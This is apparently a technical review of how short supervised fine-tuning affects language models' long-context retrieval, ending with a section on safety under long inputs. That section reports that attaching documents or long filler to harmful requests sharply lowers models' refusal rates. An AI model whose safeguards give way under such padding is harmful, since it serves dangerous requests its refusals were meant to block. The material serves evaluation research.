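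FocuSFT splits each training step into two parts. The first adds small temporary weights to the upper layers and trains them for two steps to predict the replies in the current example. The second computes the usual SFT loss with the temporary weights in place, updates the main model, and then discards the temporary weights. In both parts, tokens in prompts and tool results can attend to later ones as well as earlier ones, so the first tokens lose their special visibility. The finished model runs normally, but training takes 1.71 times as long.

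The group tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 agent conversations of at most 4,096 tokens. They tested it on BABILong, which scatters the facts needed to solve small reasoning puzzles through a long narrative.

| Training method | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 70.2 | 62.6 | 47.4 | 33.2 |
| Two-way attention only | 65.4 | 57.6 | 46.0 | 33.0 |
| Temporary weights only | 82.4 | 72.6 | 56.6 | 39.0 |
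| FocuSFT | 84.4 | 72.8 | 57.6 | 42.8 |

The same short examples produced a model that scored almost 10 points higher on inputs eight times as long as those examples. On RULER's task of finding the most common words in a 16K input, the score rose from 72.9 with standard SFT to 81.1. These results support the view that training on short examples can be made more useful for long inputs without lengthening the examples. They are not evidence that standard short SFT does harm, since BABILong scores were about the same after it as before tuning.

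It is doubtful that less dilution caused the gains. Two-way attention, the part designed to remove the sinks, lowered the scores when used alone. Pei and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch with normal use, where tokens attend only to earlier text. The temporary weights produced most of the improvement, but they are trained on the same replies that the main model must then predict, so they may supply part of the answer as well as sharpen attention to the context. The 41.4 percent figure also applies to attention during training, with two-way attention switched on, not to attention in the finished model.

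The improvement was largest at 4K, at 14.2 points, so some of it probably comes from better reasoning at any length. At 4K, accuracy on questions that combine two facts rose from 51 to 77 percent. At 16K, accuracy on questions that need only one fact, which most resemble a plain needle test, fell from 57 to 52 percent.

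## Why the studies disagree

The groups reached opposite conclusions partly because they asked different questions. Gao and colleagues compared mixtures of SFT data for ProLong and found that synthetic long examples did not help. Xu and colleagues compared Apertus 1.5 before and after SFT and found that it had lost most of its long-range retrieval ability. Both findings can be right, since short SFT may weaken a model on long inputs and mediocre synthetic examples may fail to prevent it.

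The difference in the size of the loss still needs explaining. Short SFT apparently lowered the RULER scores of UltraLong, the Llama-based models from Xu, Ping and colleagues, by about 6 points at 256K and 512K tokens. It lowered the 8B Apertus model's score by 46.5 points at 256K.

### The set-ups side by side

The table lists the conditions under which each group tuned and tested its models. B stands for a billion tokens, and a dash marks a missing figure. HypeNet is the main family of hybrid models that Zhou and colleagues tuned in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*.

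| Model | Context extension | SFT tokens | SFT learning rate | Longest SFT example | Reasoning traces | Attention | Longest test | Base scored before SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProLong | 40B | 1B | Falls to 2×10⁻⁶ | 4.1K | None | Full | 512K | Only in 5B-token trials |
| UltraLong | 1B, after Meta's 800B | Under 0.82B | 5×10⁻⁶ | Under 8K | – | Full | 1M on RULER, 4M on passkeys | Apparently, for two models |
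| Instella-Long | 40B | 1B | – | About 128K | – | Full | 128K | No |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 239B | 159B | 6×10⁻⁵ | 16K | A minority | Full | 256K | Yes |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 200B to 252B | 155B | 1×10⁻⁵ | 16K | A minority | Full | 256K | Yes |
| HypeNet | 2.3B, in conversion | At most 0.21B | – | – | All in two datasets, none in a third | Hybrid | 256K | Yes |

UltraLong's SFT total is an upper limit that assumes each of the 100,000 examples is just under 8,192 tokens long. According to Gao and colleagues, Meta used the 800 billion tokens for long-context training of Llama 3.1, the model UltraLong started from.

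The maximum example length doesn't explain the size of the loss. Apertus's maximum was twice UltraLong's, yet Apertus lost far more. ProLong's was the shortest, and the model still found two thirds of the values in its 512K lookup test after SFT.

### Amount of tuning and learning rate

Apertus used far more SFT data than the other studies. The 8B model's total was at least 190 times UltraLong's. Even the 7.8 percent that was text amounts to about 12 billion tokens, twelve times ProLong's total. This fits Gao and colleagues' suggestion that long examples become necessary only after heavy tuning on short ones.

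Although a large amount of SFT may be enough to cause a collapse, a small amount of the wrong data can also cause one, at least in a hybrid model. The hybrid HypeNet-9B lost most of its score on one needle test at 256K after 100 updates on reasoning traces.

The 8B Apertus model's learning rate was twelve times UltraLong's. The 70B model's rate was only twice UltraLong's, but that model still lost 39 points. ProLong's peak rate may have been higher still. During context extension, the rate fell to a tenth of its peak, and the same proportion in SFT would mean a peak of 2×10⁻⁵. However, rates for models of such different sizes are only loosely comparable.

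The Apertus repair stage is better evidence because it used the same model at the same constant learning rate as the damaging SFT stage. With long examples in the mixture, the 8B model regained most of its lost RULER score. A learning rate of 6×10⁻⁵ therefore doesn't destroy long-range retrieval by itself, though it may speed up both damage and recovery.

Learning rate and volume could also act together. The rough measure of movement used earlier, the sum of learning rates over all updates, was about 2.25 for the 8B Apertus model and 0.09 for the 70B. For UltraLong's SFT, it was about 0.005 if training made one pass through the data with 100 examples per update. The losses on RULER follow the same order. HypeNet doesn't fit this pattern, because even at the 8B Apertus model's learning rate, 100 updates would add up to only 0.006.

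### Reasoning traces, images and the starting model

Reasoning traces are the explanation with the clearest support from a direct comparison. Zhou and colleagues tuned the same HypeNet models on traces and on ordinary instructions and got mostly opposite results. But traces cannot account for every case. The two Qwen2.5 transformers in the same paper mostly kept their retrieval ability after training on traces, and in Apertus only a minority of examples contained traces.

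Xu and colleagues have already trained models that could show how much traces contributed to the fall in Apertus. Before the main SFT stage, they tuned an auxiliary 8B model from the same extended checkpoint, with all traces removed from the data. Prompts that this model solved at least once in eight attempts went into the final mixture without a trace. Testing this model on RULER at 256K would show whether Apertus can collapse without traces. The comparison would be imperfect because the auxiliary run used much less image data and a learning rate that decayed from 8×10⁻⁵.

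A second set of four runs is closer to a controlled test because they all start from the same extended 8B checkpoint and use sequences of 8,192 tokens.

| Training data | Traces | Conversations | Tokens over two passes | Mean length | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No | 3.48 million | 4.4B | 630 | 535 |
| Text | Yes | 3.48 million | 10.2B | 1,470 | 1,211 |
| Text, images and audio | No | 7.40 million | 19.6B | 1,320 | 2,352 |
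| Text, images and audio | Yes | 7.40 million | 27.5B | 1,860 | 3,290 |

Within each pair, the prompts and visible answers are identical. Xu and colleagues used the runs to study reasoning, vision and later reinforcement learning, not long inputs. Testing all four runs at 256K would help separate the effect of traces from that of images, although the runs with traces were also trained for more updates.

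Images remain a plausible cause because Apertus is the only model in the table that trained mostly on them during SFT. In these runs, adding images and audio did not lower average scores on 16 text benchmarks. But these scores are weak evidence about retrieval at 256K, since the main SFT stage also left short-context scores intact.

Architecture explains less of the disagreement. Hybrid models may be more fragile, but both Apertus models use full attention throughout. So does Mistral-7B, which also lost much of its retrieval ability in the tests by Zhou and colleagues.

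The starting model may matter more. ProLong, UltraLong and Instella-Long all began from models that were already instruction-tuned. Apertus began from a base model that had seen only about 3 billion tokens of instruction-formatted data, in the final phase of pretraining, so it had more behaviour to learn from SFT. This difference could explain why a collapse was reported for Apertus and not for the other three, but the difference in the amount of SFT could explain it equally well.

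### How firmly the model had learned to use long inputs

A model that has barely learned long-range retrieval may lose it more easily. The amount of context-extension training alone doesn't support this, because the 8B Apertus model received six times as much as ProLong. But before SFT, Apertus scored 54.8 at 256K, well below the roughly 72 for what appear to be the untuned UltraLong checkpoints at 256K and 512K.

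The studies also differed in how far the test inputs fell below the model's maximum training length. Xu and colleagues ran RULER at the full length on which Apertus had trained, whereas half of the tasks in ProLong's SFT comparison used inputs of 32K and 64K, at most an eighth of its 512K maximum. Gao and colleagues found that training on sequences longer than the test inputs helps. They continued training a 64K model on 4 billion more tokens, and its re-ranking score on 64K inputs was 32.9 with 512K sequences and 28.0 with 64K sequences.

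Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on how this ability grows. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, they pretrained models of five sizes on 4K sequences and then continued training on 32K sequences, for 109 combinations of model size and data. The largest model has 1.22 billion parameters, or 821 million without the embeddings that convert tokens into vectors.

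Their measure, LongPPL, covers only tokens that depend on distant text. To find these tokens, the group ran Llama-3.1-8B on government reports of about 32,000 tokens and calculated its loss on each token twice, once with the full text and once with only a local stretch of 4,096 tokens. A token qualifies if its loss is below 2 with the full text and rises by more than 2 without the distant part, which means the distant text makes the token more than seven times as likely. Only 1.4 percent of tokens qualify. LongPPL is the exponential of a model's average loss on these tokens, so lower is better.

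The group fitted this formula to the results:

$$\ln P = c_0 + c_1 N^{-\alpha} + c_2 T_s^{-\beta} + c_3 T_l^{-\gamma}$$

Here $P$ is LongPPL, $N$ is the number of non-embedding parameters, and $T_s$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of tokens in short and long pretraining. The other seven quantities are fitted constants. Fitted to the four smaller model sizes, the formula predicted $\ln P$ for the largest with an average error of 1.7 percent. Treating short and long tokens as interchangeable raised the error to 2.4 percent. The fitted $c_0$ is negative, which would eventually produce impossible predictions, so the formula applies only over a limited range and does not establish an ultimate limit.

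Qiao and colleagues then continued the largest model to about 99 billion long-training tokens at a constant learning rate. For each test, they averaged the weights of the last four checkpoints to smooth out fluctuations. A version of the formula fitted to smaller models with at most 12 billion long-training tokens predicted the whole run with an average error of 0.7 percent. In this version, $\gamma$ is 0.225, so each doubling of long data shrinks the last term by about 14 percent.

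RULER scores at 32K also kept rising, though unevenly. Between about 4 and 99 billion tokens, the score for retrieving several requested facts rose from 18.8 to 45.0. Scores for variable tracking and counting common words stayed near the bottom of the scale. When the group extended checkpoints to 128K with another 2.1 billion tokens each, the checkpoints with more 32K training generally still did better.

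The gains also persisted after SFT. Qiao and colleagues fine-tuned seven checkpoints from the 32K run on the same 2.1-billion-token mixture, three times each. The average over four long-context benchmarks generally rose with the amount of earlier long training. With twice as much SFT and one run per checkpoint, the average was 26.5 for the checkpoint with 8 billion long-training tokens and 30.0 for the one with 99 billion. Search and tool-use scores generally improved too after a separate SFT stage on agent data. The longest inputs in those tasks averaged about 11,000 to 16,000 tokens, far shorter than those of the coding agents described earlier.

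However, long-context questions and reasoning made up 40 percent of this SFT mixture, and the training sequences held 32,768 tokens. The group also compared different checkpoints after the same SFT, not each checkpoint before and after it. The study therefore shows that a better base model is still better after SFT, but not that it loses less long-input ability. If firmness protects that ability, the loss during SFT should shrink as $T_l$ grows, but nobody has measured whether it does.

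The study does help rule out one technical explanation for the Apertus result. Xu and colleagues kept the learning rate constant throughout SFT, which tends to produce lower-scoring checkpoints than a decaying rate does. In the 32K run, averaging checkpoints largely removed this disadvantage but raised RULER scores by an average of only 1.2 points. Even allowing for the different model and training stage, that effect is too small to account for a 46.5-point fall.

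### Separating the causes

The comparison shows that severe damage doesn't require hybrid attention, a very large SFT stage or a learning rate as high as 6×10⁻⁵, and that short examples alone don't always cause it. The cause of the fall in Apertus is unclear. Its SFT used an exceptional volume of data, many images and some reasoning traces, and it started from a base model that had seen few instructions. Any of these might have caused the damage, alone or in combination.

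A controlled experiment would start from one extended base model and use only text. Its SFT data would be either short or partly long, with or without reasoning traces, making four kinds. Researchers could train three runs on each kind at a constant learning rate and test checkpoints after the equivalent of 0.2, 1, 10 and 100 billion short-example tokens. Each run would cover nearly the whole range of token counts from HypeNet to Apertus.

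Example length is hard to vary without changing the amount of supervision. For the same number of tokens, a run with long examples contains far fewer answers. One solution is to keep every question and answer but surround one example in a hundred with 128,000 tokens of distracting text. If the short examples average 1,500 tokens, this raises the overall average to nearly 2,800 without changing the answers. Because traces also lengthen the data, comparisons should use runs with equal numbers of answers and updates.

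To separate damage on long inputs from a general change in performance, researchers could calculate

$$H(L) = [S_0(L) - S_1(L)] - [S_0(4\text{K}) - S_1(4\text{K})]$$

where $S_0$ and $S_1$ are the scores before and after SFT at input length $L$. If a model falls from 55 to 40 at 256K and from 90 to 88 at 4K, $H$ is 13 points. Testing at 32K, 64K, 128K and 256K would show where the damage begins.

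If volume is the main cause, $H$ should grow with training in all four conditions. If traces are the cause, $H$ should be larger in the two conditions that include them. If example length matters, the partly long data should keep $H$ low. The short and partly long runs might also match up to a billion tokens and diverge later. In that case, ProLong and Apertus would be consistent, as early and late points on the same curve.

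Repeating the runs from several stages of context extension would test whether long-context ability survives better when it is more firmly established. A run with images would test the remaining difference between Apertus and the other models. Xu and colleagues have released the Apertus base models, major intermediate checkpoints, SFT mixture and training code, so other groups could do much of this work on Apertus, which showed the largest loss.

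## What short tests can and cannot predict

Testing a model on 256K-token inputs means processing 32 times as much text as testing it on the same number of 8K-token inputs. Testing a newly tuned model only on short inputs therefore saves computation, but it assumes that the results hold for long ones. The Apertus 1.5 results are a good way to check that assumption, because Xu and colleagues tested every training stage at each doubling of length.

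### Apertus 1.5 by length

The table gives RULER scores before SFT, after it, and after the long-context SFT stage that repaired much of the damage.

| Model and stage | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before SFT | 85.9 | 81.3 | 76.1 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 54.8 |
| 8B, after SFT | 83.1 | 77.6 | 56.9 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 8.3 |
| 8B, after repair | 86.8 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 | 59.5 | 44.9 |
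| 70B, before SFT | 86.8 | 85.5 | 78.8 | 71.9 | 61.8 | 51.0 |
| 70B, after SFT | 90.9 | 88.5 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 54.1 | 12.0 |
| 70B, after repair | 90.7 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 75.4 | 65.2 | 43.9 |

At 8K, the 70B model scores 90.9 before the repair and 90.7 after it. A developer who chose between these checkpoints by that score would keep the unrepaired one, which scores 12.0 at 256K, while the repaired one scores 43.9. The developer would have no reason to suspect a problem from the 8K results, since SFT had raised the score there by 4.1 points.

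The repaired checkpoint of the 8B model scores only 3.7 points higher at 8K, but 40.6 points higher at 128K. A developer who saw only the 8K scores would pick the right checkpoint but might conclude that the repair hardly justified 35 billion tokens of training.

SFT starts to hurt the two models at different lengths. It lowers the 8B model's score by 3.7 points at 16K and 19.2 at 32K. It lowers the 70B model's score by only 1.4 points at 64K and 7.7 at 128K, then by 39.0 at 256K. Both models were trained on SFT sequences of 16,384 tokens. The 8B model's scores drop just beyond that length, but the 70B model has lost almost nothing at four times the length, so developers can't use the SFT sequence length to work out how far they need to test.

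For the 70B model, HELMET shows a loss at a shorter length than RULER does. At 16K, SFT lowered the model's HELMET score by 6.2 points, while its RULER score rose by 3.0. A broader test at a moderate length can thus detect a loss that simple retrieval misses. However, the HELMET loss grows only to 9.1 points at 128K, so extrapolating from it would not have predicted the collapse in the RULER score at 256K.

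Scores on short inputs are also a poor guide to how different models rank on long ones. Xu and colleagues tested six finished open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Their RULER scores are within 4.1 points of each other at 8K tokens but range from 56.6 to 94.9 at 128K. Llama-3.3-70B leads the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B by 1.6 points at 8K, is level with it at 64K and trails it by 22.2 points at 128K.

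### Why short scores miss the damage

An 8K test contains no two tokens more than 8,192 positions apart, so it doesn't test attention over longer distances. If a tester hides a fact at a random position in a 262,144-token input and asks about it at the end, the fact is more than 8,192 positions from the question 97 percent of the time.

Errors can also grow much faster than length. In the simplified attention example used earlier, the relevant token keeps at least half of the weight only up to a certain input length, and each unit of margin lost divides that length by 2.7. If the margin falls from 13 to 11, the length drops from 442,000 tokens to 60,000. But at 8,192 tokens, the relevant token's weight drops only from 98 to 88 percent, which may not change any answers.

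Tasks with many steps also amplify small errors. Suppose a model must follow 50 changes to a file in an 8K input and 1,600 changes in a 256K input, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. If tuning lowers its reliability per change from 99.99 to 99.95 percent, its accuracy falls from 99.5 to 97.5 percent on the short input and from 85 to 45 percent on the long one.

Averaging scores across input lengths hides what happens at the longest inputs. Over the five lengths from 8K to 128K, the 70B Apertus model averages 77.0 before SFT and 76.7 after it. Including 256K changes these averages to 72.6 and 65.9, a fall of 6.7 points, while the score at 256K alone falls by 39 points.

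An average over real traffic can rise even when SFT makes the model worse on long inputs. Suppose 95 percent of requests have 8K tokens, 5 percent have 256K, and the model does as well on them as on RULER. SFT would then raise the 70B model's average from 85.0 to 87.0, but the model would now fail most of the long requests, which contain 63 percent of all input tokens.

### Long tests that are too easy or too hard

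A long test can also mislead if it is easy. Gao and colleagues reproduced an earlier recipe for context extension whose developers had relied on needle tests and perplexity. The resulting model, based on Llama-3-8B, scored 100 on the needle test and 95.8 on HELMET's recall task, but 23.1 on re-ranking. Llama-3.1-8B also scored 100 on the needle test, but it scored 37.0 on re-ranking.

Newer models can also keep high recall scores on long inputs while getting much worse at other tasks. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on a new benchmark and several older ones. Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 100.0 on recall tasks at 8K tokens and 99.1 at 128K. Over the same range, its score fell from 91.1 to 62.8 on MRCR, where the model must reproduce one of several similar passages from a long conversation, and from 75.1 to 42.7 on GraphWalks, where it follows links through a large graph.

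*Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* reports that the damage from reasoning traces is also worse in harder needle tests and on longer inputs. At 128K, HypeNet-2B, the smallest model in the study, lost 45 percent of its score on the number test and 75 percent on the harder identifier test. But at 256K, HypeNet-9B lost more on the easier number test (86 percent) than on the identifier test (56 percent). A developer who ran only the harder test would have underestimated the damage to HypeNet-9B.

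Very hard tests also cannot show a large drop in a model that already scores badly. HypeNet-2B scored only 30.4 on the identifier test before SFT, so its score there could not have fallen by the 39.6 points it lost on the number test.

NoCha, a test with pairs of contradictory claims about recent novels, has the same limit. A model must judge both claims correctly to pass a pair, so guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues report that ProLong passed 28.4 percent of the pairs for books under 75K tokens and between 13 and 20 percent for longer ones. With scores this close to guessing or below it, NoCha could hardly measure any further damage from tuning.

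### Perplexity and testing after SFT

In 2024, Gao and colleagues rejected perplexity as a guide for developing ProLong. Perplexity is calculated like LongPPL, but over all tokens. They compared the perplexity of models trained on different shares of long documents, using the second half of 64K-token passages from books. Perplexity kept improving as the share rose to 100 percent, but the average score on long tasks was highest at 60 percent.

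Perplexity can miss a model's failure to use distant text, and one likely reason is that few tokens depend on that text. In the government reports that Qiao and colleagues used, only 1.4 percent of tokens did. If a model's loss on every one of those tokens rose by 2, its average loss would rise by 0.028 and its perplexity by less than 3 percent. A slightly better fit to the style of the text could offset that increase, even though the model had become much worse at using distant information.

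Gao and colleagues also waited until after SFT to compare context-extension recipes, because some gains appeared only then. Scores from two training runs varied about as much after SFT as before, so the extra stage did not seem to make the comparisons noisier. They ran the short-task tests before SFT so they could compare each model directly with the original Llama base model.

The group also used only part of HELMET during development and kept the remaining tasks for the final evaluation, which guards against choosing a recipe that suits only the development tasks. On one of the reserved tasks, answering with citations, ProLong scored 1.4 out of 100, though other models of its size did little better.

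Testing after SFT is a good way to find out which extended base model makes the best assistant. It cannot measure how much ability SFT removed, because every score already includes the effect of SFT.

### Decline that SFT did not cause

Models usually get worse on longer inputs even without SFT. Between 8K and 256K tokens, the 8B Apertus model's RULER score fell by 31.1 points before SFT and by 74.8 points after it. Only the additional 43.7-point decline could be attributed to SFT, so testing the model only after SFT would overstate the effect.

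This extra decline is the quantity $H(L)$ from the previous section, with 8K instead of 4K as the short length. For the 70B model at 256K, it is 78.9 minus 35.8, or 43.1 points. By this measure, SFT damaged the two models almost equally at the full window, but at 64K it damaged the 8B model much more, with 24.2 points of extra decline against 5.5 for the 70B model.

A drop in scores on longer inputs is hard to interpret because many tasks change as the input grows. Gao and colleagues cut books off at the tested length, so a longer input is more likely to contain the answer to a question about the plot. ProLong's score on such questions rises from 31.7 at 32K to 49.7 at 512K. In other tests, a longer input contains more steps, so the task is harder even for a model that handles distance perfectly.

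A test of length alone keeps the question and relevant facts the same and adds only unrelated text. BABILong comes close to this design. In the tests by Pei and colleagues described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B lost more than half of its score between 4K and 32K, both before and after short SFT.

Comparing a model before and after SFT at the same input length keeps the question, the facts and the amount of filler identical, so those can't explain a change in score. The prompt format usually still differs, because testers give the tuned model its chat format and let the base model continue the text. Subtracting the change in score at 8K from the change at the longer length removes the effect of format if that effect is the same at both lengths.

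### Base and finished models in LEAPS

LEAPS provides many of the missing scores from before tuning. Yen and colleagues built its 12 datasets to test two abilities that recall tasks largely miss. In state tracking, the model must work out the result of many changes. For example, it reads several code files and the edits programmers later made to them, then writes out a few lines as they stand after the edits. In pattern learning, it must predict something new from many examples, such as a chess player's next move from a record of earlier games.

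The group tested five commercial models at up to 512K tokens and open models at up to 128K. The commercial models had nearly perfect recall at 512K, but even they often did no better than simple guessing strategies on three of the state-tracking datasets.

Among the open models, finished versions often scored below their own base models. To combine datasets with different scales, Yen and colleagues expressed each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. On state tracking, the finished Qwen3.5-35B was 0.51 standard deviations ahead of its base model at 8K, but 0.52 behind at 16K and 0.73 behind at 128K. As with the 70B Apertus model, someone choosing between the two versions by the shortest test would have picked the one that does worse on long inputs.

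Something other than damage to long-range attention may be the cause. Yen and colleagues found that thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, often reached their output limit or settled on an overly simple rule. In one example, Qwen3.5 was asked to track balls under cups and copied out more than 800 swaps one by one until it ran out of space. Raising the reasoning limit from 16K to 32K tokens did not improve results further overall. Longer versions of these tasks also contain more swaps or edits, so the tasks do not measure the effect of length alone.

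The recall tasks are closer to a pure length test, because their longer versions mostly add irrelevant entries or text. The table compares base and finished models on these tasks, and its last column gives $H$ at 128K. A negative $H$ means the finished model declined less than its base.

| Model | Base, 8K and 128K | Finished, 8K and 128K | Extra decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProLong-8B | 96.8, 95.1 | 95.2, 92.0 | 1.5 |
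| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.7, 54.0 | 99.5, 72.5 | −18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0, 49.1 | 99.9, 37.8 | 11.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.8, 98.8 | 100.0, 99.1 | −0.1 |
| Kimi Linear | 98.6, 97.7 | 99.2, 98.4 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 95.9, 98.1 | 98.2, 93.8 | 6.6 |
| Nemotron-3-30B | 97.1, 77.0 | 88.8, 52.0 | 16.7 |

ProLong is the most informative case because short SFT is the only step between its two versions. The LEAPS figures provide the missing base-model scores and support Gao and colleagues' view that a modest amount of short SFT does little harm, at least for recall at 128K. They do not cover ProLong's full 512K window.

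The other pairs combine all the stages between base model and release, so they are weaker evidence about SFT. They do show that a finished model's scores alone can make tuning look more harmful than it was. Most of Llama-3.1-70B's drop between 64K and 128K was there before post-training. The base model falls from 95.7 to 49.1, and the finished model falls from 97.9 to 37.8. In the 8B version, post-training made the decline smaller.

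Nemotron has the largest extra decline in the table, but short training sequences are unlikely to explain it because NVIDIA used SFT sequences of 256,000 tokens. Nemotron is a thinking model, so it could have lost points by failing to finish its answers.

### A test protocol

The test lengths should come from the service the model will run in. Developers can test at the median, 90th and 99th percentile input lengths in its logs, with 8K tokens as a reference and the full context window as an upper limit. For the GLM-5.3 agents described earlier, even the median would be above 50,000 tokens. If the score falls sharply between two of these lengths, testing a length between them can narrow down where the drop begins.

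The tasks should range from easy to hard:

- a plain needle test, which checks that the model can read the input at all
- a needle test with several similar facts, of which the question concerns one
- a task that requires comparing passages across the whole input, such as re-ranking
- a task from the product itself, with an answer that a program can check.

The question and the relevant facts should stay the same at every length, with unrelated text added to make the input longer. A task is most useful when the control model scores between about 60 and 95 percent, which leaves room for the score to fall and some room for it to rise. Developers should also hold back one or two tasks until they have chosen a final checkpoint.

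At 128K, four Qwen3 models in the LEAPS tests all scored 0.0 on recall and 29.0 on GraphWalks. The identical scores suggest that a useless answer earns 29 points on GraphWalks, so an empty answer is worth scoring on each task.

Someone should also read a sample of the failures. The finished Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.0 on MRCR at every length but 98.2 on recall at 8K, so it probably failed MRCR because of how it formatted its answers, not because it couldn't find the text.

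The best control is the extended base model, tested on the same items. This works only for tasks that a base model can attempt, perhaps with worked examples in the prompt. Every base model in the LEAPS tests scored 0.0 on MRCR, so a before-and-after comparison on that task would mainly measure whether SFT had taught the model to answer. For such tasks, an early SFT checkpoint can serve as the control, but if it has already lost some ability, the comparison will understate the total loss.

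The number of items depends on how often the two models disagree. Let $\psi$ be the share of items that exactly one of them answers correctly, and $d$ the drop in accuracy that the test should detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of items at a given length is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\psi}{d^2}$$

where 7.85 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, from the normal distribution. A ten-point drop requires 157 items if the models disagree on 20 percent of them, and 236 if they disagree on 30 percent.

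If each model gets different items, $p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)$ replaces $\psi$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two accuracies. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80 to 70 percent then takes 291 items per model. Yen and colleagues used 300 items per dataset for open models, which is enough, but only 50 for commercial models because of the cost. With separate sets of 50 items, a test would reliably detect only falls of about 25 points or more from 80 percent.

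Estimating $H$ requires more items because it subtracts one difference from another. If the test uses equal numbers of separate items at the two lengths, the disagreement rates at those lengths add up. With 20 percent disagreement on long inputs and 10 percent at 8K, detecting a ten-point $H$ takes 236 items at each length. At 256K, that is about 62 million input tokens per task and model. If the test covers five lengths and treats a drop at any one of them as a finding, it needs a stricter threshold and therefore about 50 percent more items. Several questions about the same document also provide less information than the same number about different documents.

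These sample sizes account for chance in the choice of test items, but not for variation between training runs. A test of one tuned checkpoint can justify rejecting that checkpoint, but attributing a failure to the SFT recipe requires at least a second run with a different random seed, and more runs if the first two give different results.

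## Whether instruction following and safety behaviour carry over to long inputs

A model can apparently find facts in a long input and still behave less safely than it does on a short one. In the LEAPS tests, the finished version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.5 on recall tasks at 8K tokens. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model on harmful requests accompanied by documents of roughly that length. Only 13.4 percent of its answers were safe by the paper's standard, compared with 74.2 percent when it received the requests alone.

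Trained behaviour requires more than retrieval. The coding model from the first section, for example, could find the rule against changing the database schema and still break it. Declining an openly harmful request may need no retrieval, because the request often comes just before the reply.

### Qwen2.5 and short reinforcement learning

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) claims that such behaviour does carry over. The team trained Qwen2.5-Turbo, a model with a context window of up to a million tokens, with reinforcement learning on short instructions only. They did so because reinforcement learning on long inputs takes a lot of computation, and because few reward models, which score a model's answers during training, could judge answers to long tasks. The team reports that this still significantly improved the model's alignment with human preferences on long tasks.

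The reward model's criteria included harmlessness, truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance and lack of bias, so the claim of better alignment with human preferences could cover safety. But the team gives no scores for this claim and doesn't say which of these qualities improved. A clearer summary of a contract would count as better aligned even if the model had ignored a formatting rule in the system prompt.

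Turbo had also been through SFT on long examples before this stage, and the "short" instructions in the report's SFT data run up to 32,768 tokens. The result is therefore weak evidence about a model instruction-tuned only on conversations of about a thousand tokens.

Apertus 1.5 provides a later, partial test. Its preference training, in which a judge ranked the answers, is the stage closest to Qwen's method. This stage used only short prompts but raised both models' HELMET scores at 128K. However, HELMET mostly measures whether answers are correct and hardly tests refusals or whether a model follows its system prompt.

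### Harmful requests with a document attached

Lu and colleagues built their benchmark from 1,543 documents or sets of documents, averaging 5,424 words (about 7,200 tokens). Crowd workers searched the web for text on sensitive subjects and wrote three requests about each document, such as a summary of methods for stealing personal data. The researchers kept whichever of the three was most likely to produce an unsafe answer.

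Each request was tested twice with the document, once before it and once after it, and a case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. For the request alone, one safe answer was enough. This difference exaggerates the effect of the document. If a model answers safely with probability $p$ and the two answers are independent, both are safe with probability $p^2$, even if the document has no effect. The table shows the published rates for eight of the 16 models, with $p^2$ in the middle column.

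| Model | Request alone (%) | Two independent answers, $p^2$ (%) | With document (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 88.4 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.3 | 59.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 54.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.2 | 52.1 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6 | 58.7 | 19.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.6 | 30.9 | 25.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 55.1 | 13.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 44.7 | 20.0 | 20.1 |

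The scoring rule could explain Mixtral's entire decline and most of the decline for Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini. It probably explains less, because two answers to the same request tend to agree. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decline is at least 40 points larger than the rule can explain. The automated judge agreed with human labels on 92 percent of a 500-item test set, so its errors are too rare to matter much here.

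Safety tests on short requests alone would have ranked the two Llama models incorrectly for requests that come with a document. The 8B model is 18.6 points safer than the 70B on requests alone, but 12.5 points less safe when a document is included.

Lu and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate the effects of the document's content and length. In one, they combined 400 requests with the original document, an unrelated document or random words, all of the same length. Each of four models was least safe with the original document. The two GPT-4o models were clearly safer with unrelated text, but the Llama models behaved similarly in all three conditions. Much of the Llama models' decline in safety therefore seems to occur with any added text.

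The other experiment used 200 documents of more than 8,000 words, which were cut into 100-word paragraphs and rebuilt at several lengths, always keeping the most relevant paragraphs. Safety rates for the Llama models fell steadily as the documents grew. Rates for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed.

Five hundred words is about 670 tokens, less than half the length of the average text conversation in the Apertus tuning data, so a mismatch between training length and input length can't explain a drop at that length. A more likely cause is that the attached document makes a harmful request look like routine work. The results by task are consistent with this. On average, the 16 models behaved safely in 46.3 percent of question-answering cases, but in fewer than 30 percent of cases that asked for a summary, a rewrite, a list of ideas or a new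 text.

For the Llama models, length itself seems to matter, but these documents are far shorter than a coding agent's usual input. The experiment doesn't show whether the decline continues to 100,000 tokens or levels off well before that.

### Agents and system prompts at 100,000 tokens

*When Refusals Fail* (2025) tests tool-calling agents on longer inputs. In models with windows of 1 to 2 million tokens, performance on both harmless and harmful tasks had already dropped by more than 50 percent at 100K tokens. At 200K tokens, Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate for harmful requests had fallen from about 80 percent to about 10 percent, while GPT-4.1-nano's had risen from about 5 percent to about 40 percent. The type and position of the added text also affected the results.

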